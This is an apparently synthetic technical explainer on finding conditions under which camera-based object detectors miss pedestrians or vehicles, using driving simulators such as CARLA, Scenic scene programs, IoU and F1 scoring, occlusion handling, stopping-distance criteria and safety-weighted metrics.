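# Searching driving simulators for scenes in which a camera-based detector misses pedestrians or vehicles

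## Object detectors, simulators and scenes as lists of parameters

An object detector is a program, usually a neural network, that takes an image and returns a list of the objects in it. Automated vehicles and driver-assistance systems run detectors on camera images to find pedestrians and other vehicles. No detector finds all of them, so testers want to know the conditions under which a given detector fails. Testers can look for these conditions in a driving simulator, a program that draws a road from a chosen viewpoint and can redraw it with a pedestrian farther away or the sun lower in the sky.

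In a simple test, a pedestrian 1.7 m tall stands on the road in front of a simulated car. The tester sets two numbers, the distance to the pedestrian and the height of the sun, and the simulator renders the image that the car's camera would record. The detector processes the image, and a script compares its output with the ground truth, which is the true positions and classes of the objects. The simulator has these on record because it placed the objects. Suppose the detector returns a box around the pedestrian at 20 m under a high sun, but misses the pedestrian, returning no box, at 50 m with the sun just below the horizon. The tester stores both results, picks two new numbers and repeats the procedure.

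In *Systematic Testing of Convolutional Neural Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2017) ran an early version of this loop without a full simulator. They placed a picture of a car on a picture of a country road and described each combined image by three numbers between 0 and 1: the car's position from left to right, its depth in the scene, and the contrast of the image. After 1,000 such images, they found that the detector YOLO did worse as the car moved away, while another detector, SqueezeDet, had a blind spot for cars in the middle of the road on the right. They used only one background and one car model, so the blind spot may not carry over to other roads.

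Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) give a compact notation for the loop in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*. Here f is the list of numbers and choices that describe a scene, g is the simulator, h is the detector and e is the comparison with ground truth. One test is e(h(g(f))), and its result is "correct" or "incorrect". The tester controls only f and searches for values that make the result "incorrect".

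### What a detector returns and how testers score it

For each object it reports, a detector outputs a box (a rectangle in the image), a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Detectors produce many boxes with low scores, so testers set a threshold and discard the boxes that score below it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, used a threshold of 0.25 when they tested three vehicle detectors under artificial fog, darkness and rain.

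A detector can be wrong even when its confidence score is high. Li and colleagues show a night photograph in which a detector drew an almost perfect box around a train but labelled it a bus, with a confidence of 0.999. Scores can't be used to find misses, because an object that the detector overlooks gets no box and therefore no score. Finding a miss requires an independent record of what was in front of the camera.

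To decide whether a box belongs to a given object, testers compute the intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted box and the true box share divided by the area they cover together. It is 1 when the boxes coincide and 0 when they do not overlap. Suppose the true box around the pedestrian at 20 m is 30 pixels wide and 85 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 5 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 25 × 85 = 2,125 pixels and together cover 35 × 85 = 2,975, so the IoU is 0.71. If the detector's box sits 10 pixels to the right, the IoU drops to 1,700 / 3,400 = 0.5, the threshold that both Kim and colleagues and Li and colleagues use.

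The counting goes as follows:

- A true positive (TP) is a true object that an accepted box of the right class matches.
- A false positive (FP) is an accepted box that matches no true object, or a second box on an object that already has one.
- A false negative (FN), or miss, is a true object that no accepted box matches.

Suppose a scene contains five pedestrians and the detector returns four boxes. Three match pedestrians and the fourth surrounds a litter bin. This gives three true positives (TP), one false positive (FP) and two false negatives (FN). Recall, the share of true objects that the detector found, is TP / (TP + FN) = 3/5 = 0.6. Recall doesn't count false positives, so a detector that put boxes everywhere could score very well. Many testers therefore prefer the F1 score, 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), because both misses and false detections lower it. Here it is 6/9, or about 0.67.

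Papers use F1 to define failure in different ways. Kim and colleagues compute F1 for each image and call the image correct if the score exceeds 0.8. This is strict when the image contains one car, because a good box plus a duplicate gives 2/3, so the image counts as incorrect even though the detector found the car. A failure is thus a single bad image, and it need not contain a miss. Li and colleagues add up the counts over all their images and check whether the F1 computed from the totals reaches 0.65, so a failure is a weather setting under which the detector does badly across the whole set. Testers also disagree about which true objects to count, such as a pedestrian almost wholly hidden by a van.

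### Why recorded images are not enough

The alternative, testing on photographs from real roads, is slow and expensive because someone has to draw and check the true boxes on every photograph. Fremont, Yue and colleagues (2019) add in *Scenic* that some of the situations testers most need, such as car accidents, may be impossible to collect in large numbers. A camera car can drive for a long time before it meets a pedestrian in dark clothes, at dusk, in fog, 40 m ahead.

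Recordings also make it hard to tell why a detector fails. Some datasets contain repeated drives along the same road in different weather, but Li and colleagues point out that the vehicles on the road can change between drives. If a detector finds fewer cars in the foggy recording, the fog may be responsible, or the cars may have been farther away that day.

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by editing photographs, adding fog, rain or darkness to the same street scene. This isolates the effect of the weather but leaves every vehicle where the camera recorded it, so it cannot show how the detector would have responded to the same vehicle 20 m farther away. In a simulator, the tester can move the vehicle too. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) started from a base case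 in which a simulated car approaches a stop sign at 30 miles per hour in clear weather. They then changed the weather or put an obstruction near the sign, keeping the road, speed and driving behaviour the same so that they could attribute any change in the detectors' output to what they had altered. However, a detector may respond differently to a rendered street than to a real one.

### Writing a scene as a program

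A scene here is a single moment in the simulator, and the scene parameters are the numbers and choices that generate it. Kim and colleagues rendered their scenes in the video game Grand Theft Auto V (GTA V), which has a large map and realistic traffic. Their parameters were the weather (14 named types, from "Extrasunny" to "Blizzard"), the time of day, and each car's model, colour, heading and position. A search can vary only what the simulator lets its users control. If there is no setting for reflective clothing, for example, the search can't show whether it affects detection.

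Setting a range for each parameter is not enough to produce sensible scenes. Fremont and colleagues give the example of 12 cars placed uniformly at random, some of which would face sideways or backward, while others would overlap. To address this, they designed Scenic, a programming language in which each program describes a probability distribution over scenes, and running the program draws one scene. The program below describes the pedestrian case for CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator.

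```
param map = localPath('Town01.xodr')
param carla_map = 'Town01'
param weather = Uniform('ClearNoon', 'ClearSunset')
model scenic.simulators.carla.model
ego = new Car with visibleDistance 80
walker = new Pedestrian ahead of ego by Range(5, 60),
    with regionContainedIn road
require ego can see walker
require (distance to intersection) > 20
```

The first two lines choose the map, a small town that comes with CARLA. CARLA's *Scenic* guide sets up its example the same way. The third line picks one of two preset weather settings with equal probability. The `model` line loads the definitions of cars, pedestrians and roads for CARLA.

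The car carrying the camera is named `ego`. The program gives it no position, so Scenic puts it at a random point on a road, facing in the direction of traffic. The next statement places a pedestrian at a distance drawn uniformly from 5 to 60 m ahead of the car, and `regionContainedIn road` keeps the pedestrian on the carriageway instead of the pavement. The program doesn't specify the pedestrian's appearance, so Scenic chooses uniformly among CARLA's pedestrian models. A tester who wants the same 1.7 m pedestrian every time has to name a model.

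The two `require` lines constrain the scene so that the pedestrian is in view and the car is more than 20 m from an intersection. Writing `require[0.5]` instead of `require` would create a soft constraint, which must hold with a probability of at least one half. The program sets `visibleDistance 80` because the default is 50 m, according to Scenic's *Syntax Guide*. With the default, the visibility requirement would remove the most distant pedestrians from the test, and the tester might never notice.

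Constraints also change the distribution of scenes, because Scenic discards any draw that breaks a hard requirement. In this program, a pedestrian 60 m straight ahead stands on the road only if the road runs fairly straight for 60 m, while a pedestrian 5 m ahead is on the road almost anywhere. The accepted scenes will therefore contain fewer distant pedestrians than `Range(5, 60)` suggests, and those pedestrians will mostly stand on straight roads. If the detector does badly at long range, the tester has to rule out straight roads as a cause before attributing the misses to distance.

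### CARLA's controls and the number of scenes

Each weather name in the program stands for a set of numbers, which the tester can also specify directly. CARLA's *Python API reference* lists these parameters and their ranges. The table shows five of them, next to the levels that Vassilev and colleagues used in their first set of experiments.

| Control | Range in CARLA | Levels in Vassilev and colleagues |
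|---|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0 to 100 | 0, 33.33, 66.67 |
| Precipitation | 0 to 100 | 0, 33.33, 66.67 |
| Fog density | 0 to 100 | 0, 33.33, 66.67 |
| Sun azimuth (compass direction) | 0° to 360° | 0°, 120°, 240° |
| Sun altitude (height above the horizon) | −90° to 90° | −10°, 23.33°, 56.67° |

Each control acts independently. Increasing the rain does not wet the road or form puddles, which have separate settings. A tester can therefore change one factor alone, but can also create a downpour from a cloudless sky onto a dry street. Anyone who wants consistent weather has to script it. According to the same reference, these settings affect only the ordinary colour camera and not the physics, so simulated rain does not make the tyres slip.

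CARLA can also supply the ground truth. A script can read the position, size and orientation of the boxes around objects, then use the camera's position to calculate the rectangle that each object should occupy in the image.

Even a coarse grid over a few controls produces many scenes. Vassilev and colleagues varied five weather factors at three levels each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They crossed these with four occlusion settings, from an unobstructed stop sign to a heavily camouflaged one, to get 972 scenes, each a whole approach to the sign with many images. Li and colleagues used nine levels of three factors, which gives 9³ = 729 settings, and ran the detector on their full set of edited photographs for each setting. For a study of radar, *RLM* (2025) combined seven weather presets with six sun heights and eight sun directions to get 336 configurations, then added random variation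 to the sun's height.

If each of k factors has n levels, there are nᵏ possible scenes. CARLA's source file *WeatherParameters.h* defines 14 weather controls in a newer version of the simulator, including one for dust storms. Three levels of each would give about 4.8 million combinations, even with every pedestrian in a fixed position. Ten levels of eight factors give 100 million scenes, and a single computer processing one image per second would need more than three years to get through them. Using several maps multiplies the total again, though suitable maps can be scarce. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) used CARLA 0.9.15 because version 0.10.0 had too few maps of normal roads when the project began.

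A large grid can still have gaps. The 972 settings include sun positions 10° below the horizon and 23° above it but none in between, so they omit a sun just above the horizon, shining straight into the camera. Fog stops at two thirds of CARLA's maximum. Vassilev and colleagues widened the ranges in a second set of 1,056 scenarios and used the first set's results to choose where to look more closely. Other methods take this idea further by using earlier results to choose each new scene.

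### The tester's mix of scenes and the operational design domain

Each of these designs fixes how often each condition appears in the test, and that frequency need not match real driving. Sometimes it comes from a software default rather than a deliberate choice. If a Scenic program for CARLA leaves the weather unset, Scenic draws uniformly from the simulator's presets. CARLA's reference lists fourteen presets, seven at noon and seven at sunset, and six of the fourteen include rain. On average, half of the scenes therefore take place at sunset, and none take place at night.

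The mix of test scenes directly affects the score. Kim and colleagues tested SqueezeDet on four Scenic programs, using the same rule for a correct image each time, and the share of correct images ranged from 61.7 to 89.6 percent across the programs. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a simpler example of a classifier that recognises 95 percent of cats and 85 percent of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94 percent, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86 percent. Both calculate accuracy correctly, but neither result matches the 90.7 percent expected in Germany, which has about three dogs for every four cats.

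The conditions to test depend on the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, light and weather, in which its makers designed it to drive itself. A pedestrian at midnight is outside the ODD of a shuttle that runs only by day at low speed, so a miss in that scene reveals little about the shuttle's performance in service. The scene does belong in tests of a robotaxi that works all night. Testers can therefore use the ODD to decide how far each range should extend, including how much fog to simulate and whether the sun's altitude should go down to −90° or stop at the horizon.

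A list of permitted conditions does not include how common each one is. Wiesbrock argues that testers also need these frequencies, and proposes attaching probabilities to the conditions in an ODD so that a test set can contain ordinary and critical situations in their real proportions. A tester searching for misses departs from those proportions on purpose. If the tester suspects that a detector fails at dusk, they will render many dusk scenes, and the percentage of scenes with a miss will depend on that number as well as on the detector.

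## What counts as a miss, and which misses are dangerous

The percentage of scenes with a miss also depends on what the tester calls a miss. Two testers can run the same detector on the same images and report different misses because one accepts a loosely drawn box or leaves out pedestrians who are mostly hidden. If earlier results guide the choice of new scenes, the definition also affects which scenes the simulator renders. Testers therefore need to settle the definition before the search begins.

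### Loose boxes, low scores and wrong labels

The true box of the pedestrian 20 m away is 30 pixels wide and 85 tall. A predicted box of the same size has an IoU of 0.45 if it sits between 11 and 12 pixels too far to one side. Since 85 pixels correspond to 1.7 m, the box is off by about 23 cm. At the usual threshold of 0.5, the pedestrian counts as missed, although the detector clearly responded to someone standing there.

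Different errors can produce the same overlap score. A box that covers only the upper 45 percent of the pedestrian scores 0.45, and so does a box that contains the whole pedestrian but has 2.2 times the right area. The first box leaves out the feet, so it could mislead a program that judges distance from their position, while the oversized box would mainly make the car leave too much room. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) proposes a stricter test for 3D boxes, which checks whether the predicted box covers the object as seen from the vehicle.

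A fixed IoU threshold is also harder to meet at long range. At 50 m the same pedestrian's box is only 12 by 34 pixels. A sideways error of 5 pixels gives an IoU of 0.71 at 20 m but only 7/17 = 0.41 at 50 m. Some misses that a tester attributes to distance may therefore come from the scoring rule. The tester can count these by rescoring the same output with a threshold of 0.3.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that its developers built and tested entirely in a simulator, with an IoU threshold of 0.5. In one image the predicted box had an IoU of only 0.3, probably because a single visible pixel below the pedestrian's arm had stretched the true box. In another, the predicted box was too large and had an IoU of 0.4. The developers counted both as false positives, but pointed out that braking would have been right if either pedestrian had been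 on a collision course. They defined a false negative as a pedestrian for whom the detector returns no box at all. In their results, however, true positives and false negatives add up exactly to the number of pedestrians, so they must also have counted pedestrians whose boxes fell below the threshold as misses.

Detectors that estimate positions in metres raise the same problem. In *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) match a detection to an object if their centres lie within 2 m of each other. They note that an object detected 2.1 m from its true position counts as missed, even though a real planner (the program that chooses the vehicle's path and speed) might cope with the error.

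What counts as a miss also depends on the detector's confidence threshold. SMIRK's developers chose 0.448 to keep false detections below one per thousand images, while Li and colleagues used 0.25. A pedestrian boxed with a confidence of 0.3 is therefore a miss under SMIRK's threshold but a detection under Li and colleagues'. Lowering the threshold usually removes misses but adds false detections, so a count of misses is hard to interpret without the count of false detections.

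SMIRK has a second filter, which discards detections in images that look unlike its training data. The filter is meant to stop the car from braking for cones and pyramids, and it cut false detections within 80 m from 330 to 23. But misses within 50 m rose from 165 to 2,927, or from 0.18 to 3.2 percent of the images. The tester has to decide whether to test the neural network alone or together with its filters.

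Finally, a detector may draw an accurate box around a pedestrian but give it the wrong label. The counting rules described earlier treat this as a miss, the same as drawing no box. The box still gives the vehicle a sign that something is there, but Vassilev and colleagues warn that mistaking a pedestrian for a stationary object can lead to the wrong manoeuvre. A tester can separate mislabelled pedestrians from undetected ones by matching the boxes twice, once requiring the labels to agree and once ignoring them. A pedestrian who is matched only when labels are ignored was detected but mislabelled.

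### One object, one image or a run of frames

Scoring whole images can hide a miss. Under Kim and colleagues' rule, an image passes if its F1 score exceeds 0.8. If the detector finds three of four cars and makes no false detections, F1 is 6/7, or about 0.86, and the image passes despite the missed car. If it finds two of three, again with no false detections, F1 is exactly 0.8 and the image fails. For a tester looking for overlooked pedestrians, it is better to count each pedestrian separately.

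Video adds a choice about time. Suppose a detector processes ten frames per second and finds a pedestrian in every second frame for five seconds. Compare this with a detector that misses the pedestrian for two and a half seconds and then finds them in every frame:

| Measure | Found in every second frame | Missed for 2.5 s, then found |
|---|---|---|
| Share of frames with a miss | 50% | 50% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 46 of 46 | 24 of 46 |
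| Longest run of missed frames | 1 | 25 |
| Found at least once | Yes | Yes |

The second row follows a requirement for SMIRK that, in 99 percent of five-frame sequences, the system miss a pedestrian within 80 m at most once. The flickering detection is much worse by this measure, but it is probably better for a car, because a tracker, a program that links detections from one frame to the next, can bridge a single-frame gap. In 2.5 seconds without a detection, a car at 30 mph covers 34 m. A limit on the longest run of misses would catch a gap that long.

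Even under a precise rule, the same result can pass or fail depending on which limit is applied. With the second filter on, 2.3 percent of SMIRK's sequences in the final test contained two or more misses. The developers report a pass because their results table sets the limit at 3 percent, but the requirement as originally written allows only 1 percent.

### Pedestrians the camera cannot see

A simulator's list of true objects can include objects that are invisible in the image. When a script retrieves the boxes in the camera's field of view from CARLA, they include boxes for cars behind buildings. Chaar, Raiyn and Weidl (2025), in *Improve bounding box in Carla Simulator*, call these "ghost boxes". If the tester leaves them in, every hidden car counts as a miss, and a search for misses will favour streets with many walls.

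To remove boxes around cars hidden from the camera, Chaar and colleagues use CARLA's segmentation camera, which colours each pixel by the class of object it shows. They keep a car's box only if at least 10 percent of the pixels in it have the colour for cars. Earlier filters compared the distance to the object's centre with the distance a depth camera measured there, so they deleted partly visible cars whose centres were blocked.

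The filter deletes a person at 20 m from the list if only ten pixels of them are visible, because the full box holds 2,550 pixels and ten are 0.4 percent of it. A detector that finds nothing then gets a perfect score. At about 100 m the full box holds only 100 pixels, so the same ten are just enough to keep the person on the list. The 10 percent limit is adjustable, but any fixed value will delete some partly visible people. The filter also checks a pixel's class but not which object it belongs to, so a car completely hidden behind another car can stay on the list.

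Rendering each frame twice distinguishes pedestrians who are hidden from those who look small because they are far away. In *Occlusion for Free*, Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues (2026) rendered 573 CARLA frames once as they were and once without the objects in front of pedestrians. A pedestrian's visibility is the number of their pixels in the normal image divided by the number in the cleared one. If ten pixels show in the normal image and 1,000 in the cleared one, visibility is 0.01. A distant pedestrian who fills only ten pixels in both images has a visibility of 1. Walls that belong to the map stay in both images unless the tester removes them too, so they need separate treatment.

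Onyenweaku and colleagues counted a pedestrian as occluded, or partly hidden, if their visibility was below 0.8, as it was for 1,493 of 3,293 pedestrians. Such a limit can greatly affect the measured miss rate. In their tests on KITTI, a collection of real photographs from German roads, their detector missed 3 percent of fully visible pedestrians, 10 percent of partly occluded ones and 27 percent of largely occluded ones. At those rates, it would miss 15 percent of pedestrians in a test set split evenly between fully visible and largely occluded ones, but only 3 percent if the occluded half were dropped.

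Excluding barely visible pedestrians makes the detector's own errors easier to study, but a child about to step out between parked cars may be almost invisible, and the car still has to avoid the child. Testers who record each pedestrian's visibility as a number can report results with and without the barely visible ones.

### The distance at which a miss becomes dangerous

Many misses have no consequences. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) call these benign and contrast them with hazardous misses. Whether a miss is hazardous depends on the driving situation as well as the detector. In their main example, a car waits to turn left at an intersection. If its detector misses an oncoming vehicle for several frames, the car may begin the turn and cause a crash. The same misses would be harmless if the car stayed where it was. Salay and colleagues therefore define a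 hazardous pattern as a driving scenario paired with the sequences of misses that would lead to a crash in it. One of their patterns of misses is the set of drives in which the detector misses something within 20 m in at least 30 percent of the frames.

For an obstacle straight ahead, basic mechanics gives the distance at which a miss becomes dangerous. The car first travels some way before the brakes act. It then slows down at a rate of at most f × g, where f is the coefficient of friction between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A car with speed v needs a distance of v²/(2fg) to stop at that rate. With the speed s in kilometres per hour, this becomes s²/(254f), which Vassilev and colleagues round to:

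```
reaction distance = s × r / 3.6
braking distance  = s² / (250 × f)
stopping distance = reaction distance + braking distance
```

Here r is the reaction time in seconds, and distances are in metres. The first two rows below are worked examples from Vassilev and colleagues, and the others use the same formula with different values.

| Speed | Reaction time | Road | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|---|
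| 30 mph | 1 s | Dry asphalt (f = 0.75) | 25.8 m |
| 30 mph | 1 s | Wet asphalt (f = 0.25) | 50.7 m |
| 30 mph | 1 s | Ice (f = 0.1) | 106.7 m |
| 30 mph | 0.3 s | Dry asphalt | 16.5 m |
| 30 mph | 2 s | Dry asphalt | 39.3 m |
| 60 mph | 1 s | Dry asphalt | 76.5 m |

At 30 mph on a dry road, a detector that misses a pedestrian at 50 m still has time to correct the miss, but on a wet road it has almost none. CARLA's rain doesn't change tyre grip, so a tester has to add the longer wet-road stopping distance to the scoring manually.

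The formula describes hard braking. With f = 0.75 the car slows at about 7.4 m/s². Kaul and colleagues class braking above 6 m/s² as an emergency and only braking up to 2 m/s² as comfortable. Even on a dry road, a stop from 30 mph at 2 m/s² takes 58 m, including the distance covered during the reaction time.

A car can still hit a pedestrian whom its detector finds in every frame. In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK started braking at the first possible moment every time, yet the car hit two of them. One started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the other started 15 m away.

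### The NIST tests with a stop sign

Vassilev and colleagues used stopping distance as a pass mark for detectors. Their simulated car approached a stop sign at 30 mph while five detectors processed the images: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, two versions of DETR, and RT-DETR. All five were pretrained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs. At each distance, the researchers set any stop-sign confidence below 0.2 to zero, then calculated the mean and standard deviation across the five detectors.

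To pass, the mean confidence must reach 0.75 while the car is still more than 25.55 m from the sign (slightly less than the 25.84 m in their worked example). On a graph of mean confidence against distance, these two limits mark off a region they call the safety quadrant. After entering this region, the mean must not fall below 0.75 as the car gets closer, because a drop might make a planner stop braking halfway.

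This definition of success is demanding and quite different from a count of misses. If one detector misses the sign completely, the other four need an average confidence of about 0.94 to keep the mean at 0.75. Because the criterion uses the mean, a failure does not show that any particular detector missed the sign. The criterion also does not take into account the position of the box.

The test is lenient for rainy scenes, because the researchers applied the same limit of 25.55 m to them even though it assumes dry asphalt. With the wet-road value from their example, the detectors would have had to recognise the sign at twice that distance.

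The researchers applied this test to their first set of 972 scenarios and to a second set of 1,056, which added new obstacles such as trees, bushes and poles, as well as signs with graffiti or altered colours. In clear weather with nothing in the way, the mean passed 0.75 well before the stopping distance, and the detectors agreed more and more as the car approached. Many of the other scenarios went similarly well.

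Fog and the height of the sun had the largest effects among the weather settings. As fog density rose from 0 to 67 percent of the maximum, YOLOv8's average confidence fell at every level of occlusion. Its results varied most in thick fog with the sun 10° below the horizon. Occlusion delayed recognition, and recognition generally worsened with distance. The table shows the eight simulated failures that Vassilev and colleagues describe in detail.

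| Weather and light | Sign | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it rose above 0.75 for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | Partly behind an ambulance | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Heavy rain, night | Partly behind an ambulance | About 0 | 12.55 m |
| Heavy rain, daytime | Partly behind an ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Cloud, rain and fog, night | Partly behind an ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
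| Maximum rain, fog, low sun | Partly behind a tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Clear, high sun | Altered colour and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Clear, sun at −10° straight ahead | Altered colour and texture | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Thick fog, low sun | Altered colour and texture | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

All of these are serious at 30 mph. A car that recognises the sign at 13.55 m travels 13.4 m during a reaction time of one second, so it is almost at the sign when it starts to brake. On a dry road, it could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 19 mph or less.

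The individual cases are weaker evidence about the effects of weather than their descriptions suggest. With the ambulance in the way, recognition came at 13.55 m in clear daylight and at 11 to 12 m on a rainy, foggy night, so most of the delay occurred even without bad weather. The detector reached lasting confidence about the altered sign earlier in thick fog than in sunshine. The researchers call the scene with the sun straight ahead a case of glare, but the sun was set 10° below the horizon, where a real sun could not dazzle a camera. The average over many scenarios is much stronger evidence for the effect of fog than any of these examples.

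Two cases show why the rule against falling confidence is useful. In heavy rain at night, mean confidence climbed to 0.68 at 16.55 m, then dropped to 0.55 before recovering. With the tree, it passed 0.75 at 19.55 m and immediately fell again. The standard deviation is harder to interpret because it measures only how much the five detectors disagree, so it can be low when all of them have missed the sign. For example, with the altered sign in sunshine, the mean fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 m while the detectors agreed closely.

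Vassilev and colleagues also made two runs with a real car, in which a person stood partly in front of the sign and a human driver stayed in control. At 10 mph, mean confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 m, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, and recovered by 7 m. The stopping distance at that speed is 5.84 m, so the car still had just enough room to stop, but the researchers class the run as unsafe because of the drop. At 25 mph, all five detectors missed the sign until the car was within its stopping distance, and mean confidence reached 0.75 only at about 13 m. Two runs can show that such failures occur on a real road, but not how often they occur or whether speed explains the difference between the runs.

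### From stop signs to pedestrians

A stop sign is about the easiest object a safety test could use. It is flat, red and stationary, has a standard shape and size, and faces the driver. Pedestrians differ in height, clothing and posture, and may stand in groups or push a bicycle. We therefore can't infer from the NIST results at what distance the same detectors would find a pedestrian in the same fog. The researchers list the single object class as a limitation, along with CARLA's simplified weather and the lack of motion blur in its images.

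The pass mark for signs also has to change for pedestrians. A car approaching a sign needs to stop at a fixed point, but a pedestrian can enter the road when the car is already closer than its stopping distance. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) describes a simulated test in which the car is 1.4 seconds from collision, or 19 m away at 30 mph, when the pedestrian is directly in front of it. The search varies the pedestrian's speed from 1.5 to 6 m/s, the colours of their clothes, and the model of the vehicle next to them. The method checks separately whether the sensor and the whole vehicle meet their requirements. To avoid a collision in this test, the car must react before the pedestrian is in its path, so the detector also has to find people at the roadside.

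### Weighting objects by their relevance to the vehicle

With several road users in a scene, a single distance limit is too crude. A pedestrian 15 m away may be walking off down a side street, while a car 60 m away may be heading straight for the vehicle. Several researchers have therefore proposed scores in which each object counts according to its relevance. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, assume that everything keeps its current speed and direction, and calculate how close each object will come to the vehicle and when. The weight w combines three parts:

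```
w_d = max(0, 1 − (current distance / D)²)
w_r = max(0, 1 − (distance at closest approach / R)²)
w_t = max(0, 1 − (time until closest approach / T)²)
w   = 1 − (1 − w_d) × (1 − w_r) × (1 − w_t)
```

The tester chooses the limits D, R and T. Safety-weighted recall is the total weight of the objects the detector found, calculated from its own estimates of their position and speed, divided by the true total weight of all objects.

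Suppose a car travels at 30 mph towards two people standing still. Anna is in its lane, 20 m ahead. Ben is 40 m ahead and 8 m to the side. Because the car is heading directly for Anna, her w_r is 1, so her total weight is 1 whatever the limits are. Ben's weight is 0.94 with wide limits (D = 50 m, R = 10 m, T = 8 s) and 0 with narrow ones (D = 25 m, R = 5 m, T = 2 s). A detector that finds only Ben has an ordinary recall of 0.5. If it estimates his position and speed correctly, its weighted recall is 0.48 with the wide limits and 0 with the narrow ones.

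Ceccarelli and Montecchi tried 1,500 combinations of limits on nine detectors, using cars in nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives. When a detection had to lie within 0.5 m of the true position, 567 combinations ranked the detectors differently from the standard score. When the allowed distance was 4 m, 1,425 did. The choice of weights can therefore change which detector looks best, and there is no neutral way to set the limits. The assumption of constant speed is weakest for pedestrians. If Ben is standing at the kerb and about to step off, a prediction based on his current speed has him staying there.

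Kaul and colleagues use a physical quantity instead of an abstract weight. At each moment of a miss, they calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake if it detected the object then, and they record the highest value. For a stationary object at distance d, the required deceleration is v²/(2(d − vt)), where v is the car's speed and t is the reaction time, set at 0.3 s. At 30 mph, a car that first detects a pedestrian standing in its lane at 40 m must brake at 2.5 m/s², which they class as moderate. At 20 m the required deceleration is 5.6 m/s², which they class as critical, and at 15 m it is 8.2 m/s², beyond their limit for an emergency.

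By these measures, most errors are minor, with between 65 and 93 percent of them, counting both misses and false detections, falling below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose. But the number of dangerous misses depends heavily on how one decides whether a collision is possible. Their main method checks whether the two vehicles could meet within five seconds if both were free to speed up, brake or swerve within set limits. On nuScenes, it rated 2,946 misses across three detection systems as critical or worse. A stricter method, which follows a single predicted path for each vehicle, gave that rating to 47. Neither method considers lanes, and about 90 percent of the missed cars that the main method rated critical were off the vehicle's path. Kaul and colleagues recommend using the scores to pick out cases to examine, not to certify a vehicle.

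Other measures also account for the harm a collision would cause. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2025) includes an object's size and the potential damage along with its speed, direction and distance. *EPSM* (2025) estimates severity separately for collisions with other vehicles and with more vulnerable road users, such as pedestrians. It also considers whether the vehicle has identified its lane correctly.

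All of these weights depend on assumptions about what the vehicle will do. Missing Ben matters if the planner slows down whenever someone stands near the kerb, but not if it reacts only to people in its lane. One response is to include a planner in the measurement. *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020) compares the plan that a planner makes from the detected objects with the plan it makes from the true ones, so an error counts only if it changes the plan. When people judged which detection errors were worse, they agreed with this measure more often than with the standard scores. However, *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) points out that the same detections can get a different score with a different planner, so results are comparable only if the planner is the same.

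It is also unclear whether such measures predict driving quality better than standard detection scores, which ignore relevance. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) connected detectors to a planner that drove a simulated car, then compared the quality of the driving with scores calculated beforehand. The average difference between planned paths correlated at 0.78 with the driving score, but standard detection scores correlated considerably more strongly. The experiment used only one planner and a simple driving score, so the result may not hold for other vehicles, but it is still a good reason to report unweighted results alongside weighted ones.

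In a simulator, the tester can easily store the detector's best box for each pedestrian in each frame, with its IoU, label and confidence, along with the pedestrian's distance, speed and visibility. Anyone can then apply a different threshold or weight without rendering the images again. But they can't recover scenes that the search skipped because similar scenes showed no sign of a miss under the original definition.

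## Why distance and poor light cause misses

Vassilev and colleagues report that distance, fog and a low sun all made recognition worse in the stop-sign tests. A distant object covers fewer pixels in the image, and poor light makes each of those pixels less informative.

### How distance shrinks a pedestrian

The height of an object in an image depends on its real height, its distance and the camera's focal length:

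```
height in pixels       = focal length in pixels × real height / distance
focal length in pixels = (image width / 2) / tan(field of view / 2)
```

A camera with an image 1,600 pixels wide and a horizontal field of view of 70 degrees has a focal length of 800 / tan 35°, or about 1,142 pixels. The earlier examples, with boxes 85 pixels tall at 20 m, used a camera with a slightly wider view and a focal length of 1,000 pixels. Many detectors first shrink the image, often to a width of 640 pixels, to reduce computation. The table shows the size of a pedestrian 1.7 m tall and 0.6 m wide before and after this step.

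| Distance | Height, full image | Box area, full image | Height, shrunk image | Box area, shrunk image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 97 pixels | 3,330 pixels | 39 pixels | 530 pixels |
| 50 m | 39 pixels | 530 pixels | 16 pixels | 85 pixels |
| 100 m | 19 pixels | 130 pixels | 8 pixels | 21 pixels |

Doubling a pedestrian's distance from the camera halves their height in the image and quarters their area. Shrinking the image from 1,600 to 640 pixels wide reduces the pedestrian's size as much as moving them 2.5 times farther away. A child 1.1 m tall at 50 m has the same height in the image as a 1.7 m adult at 77 m.

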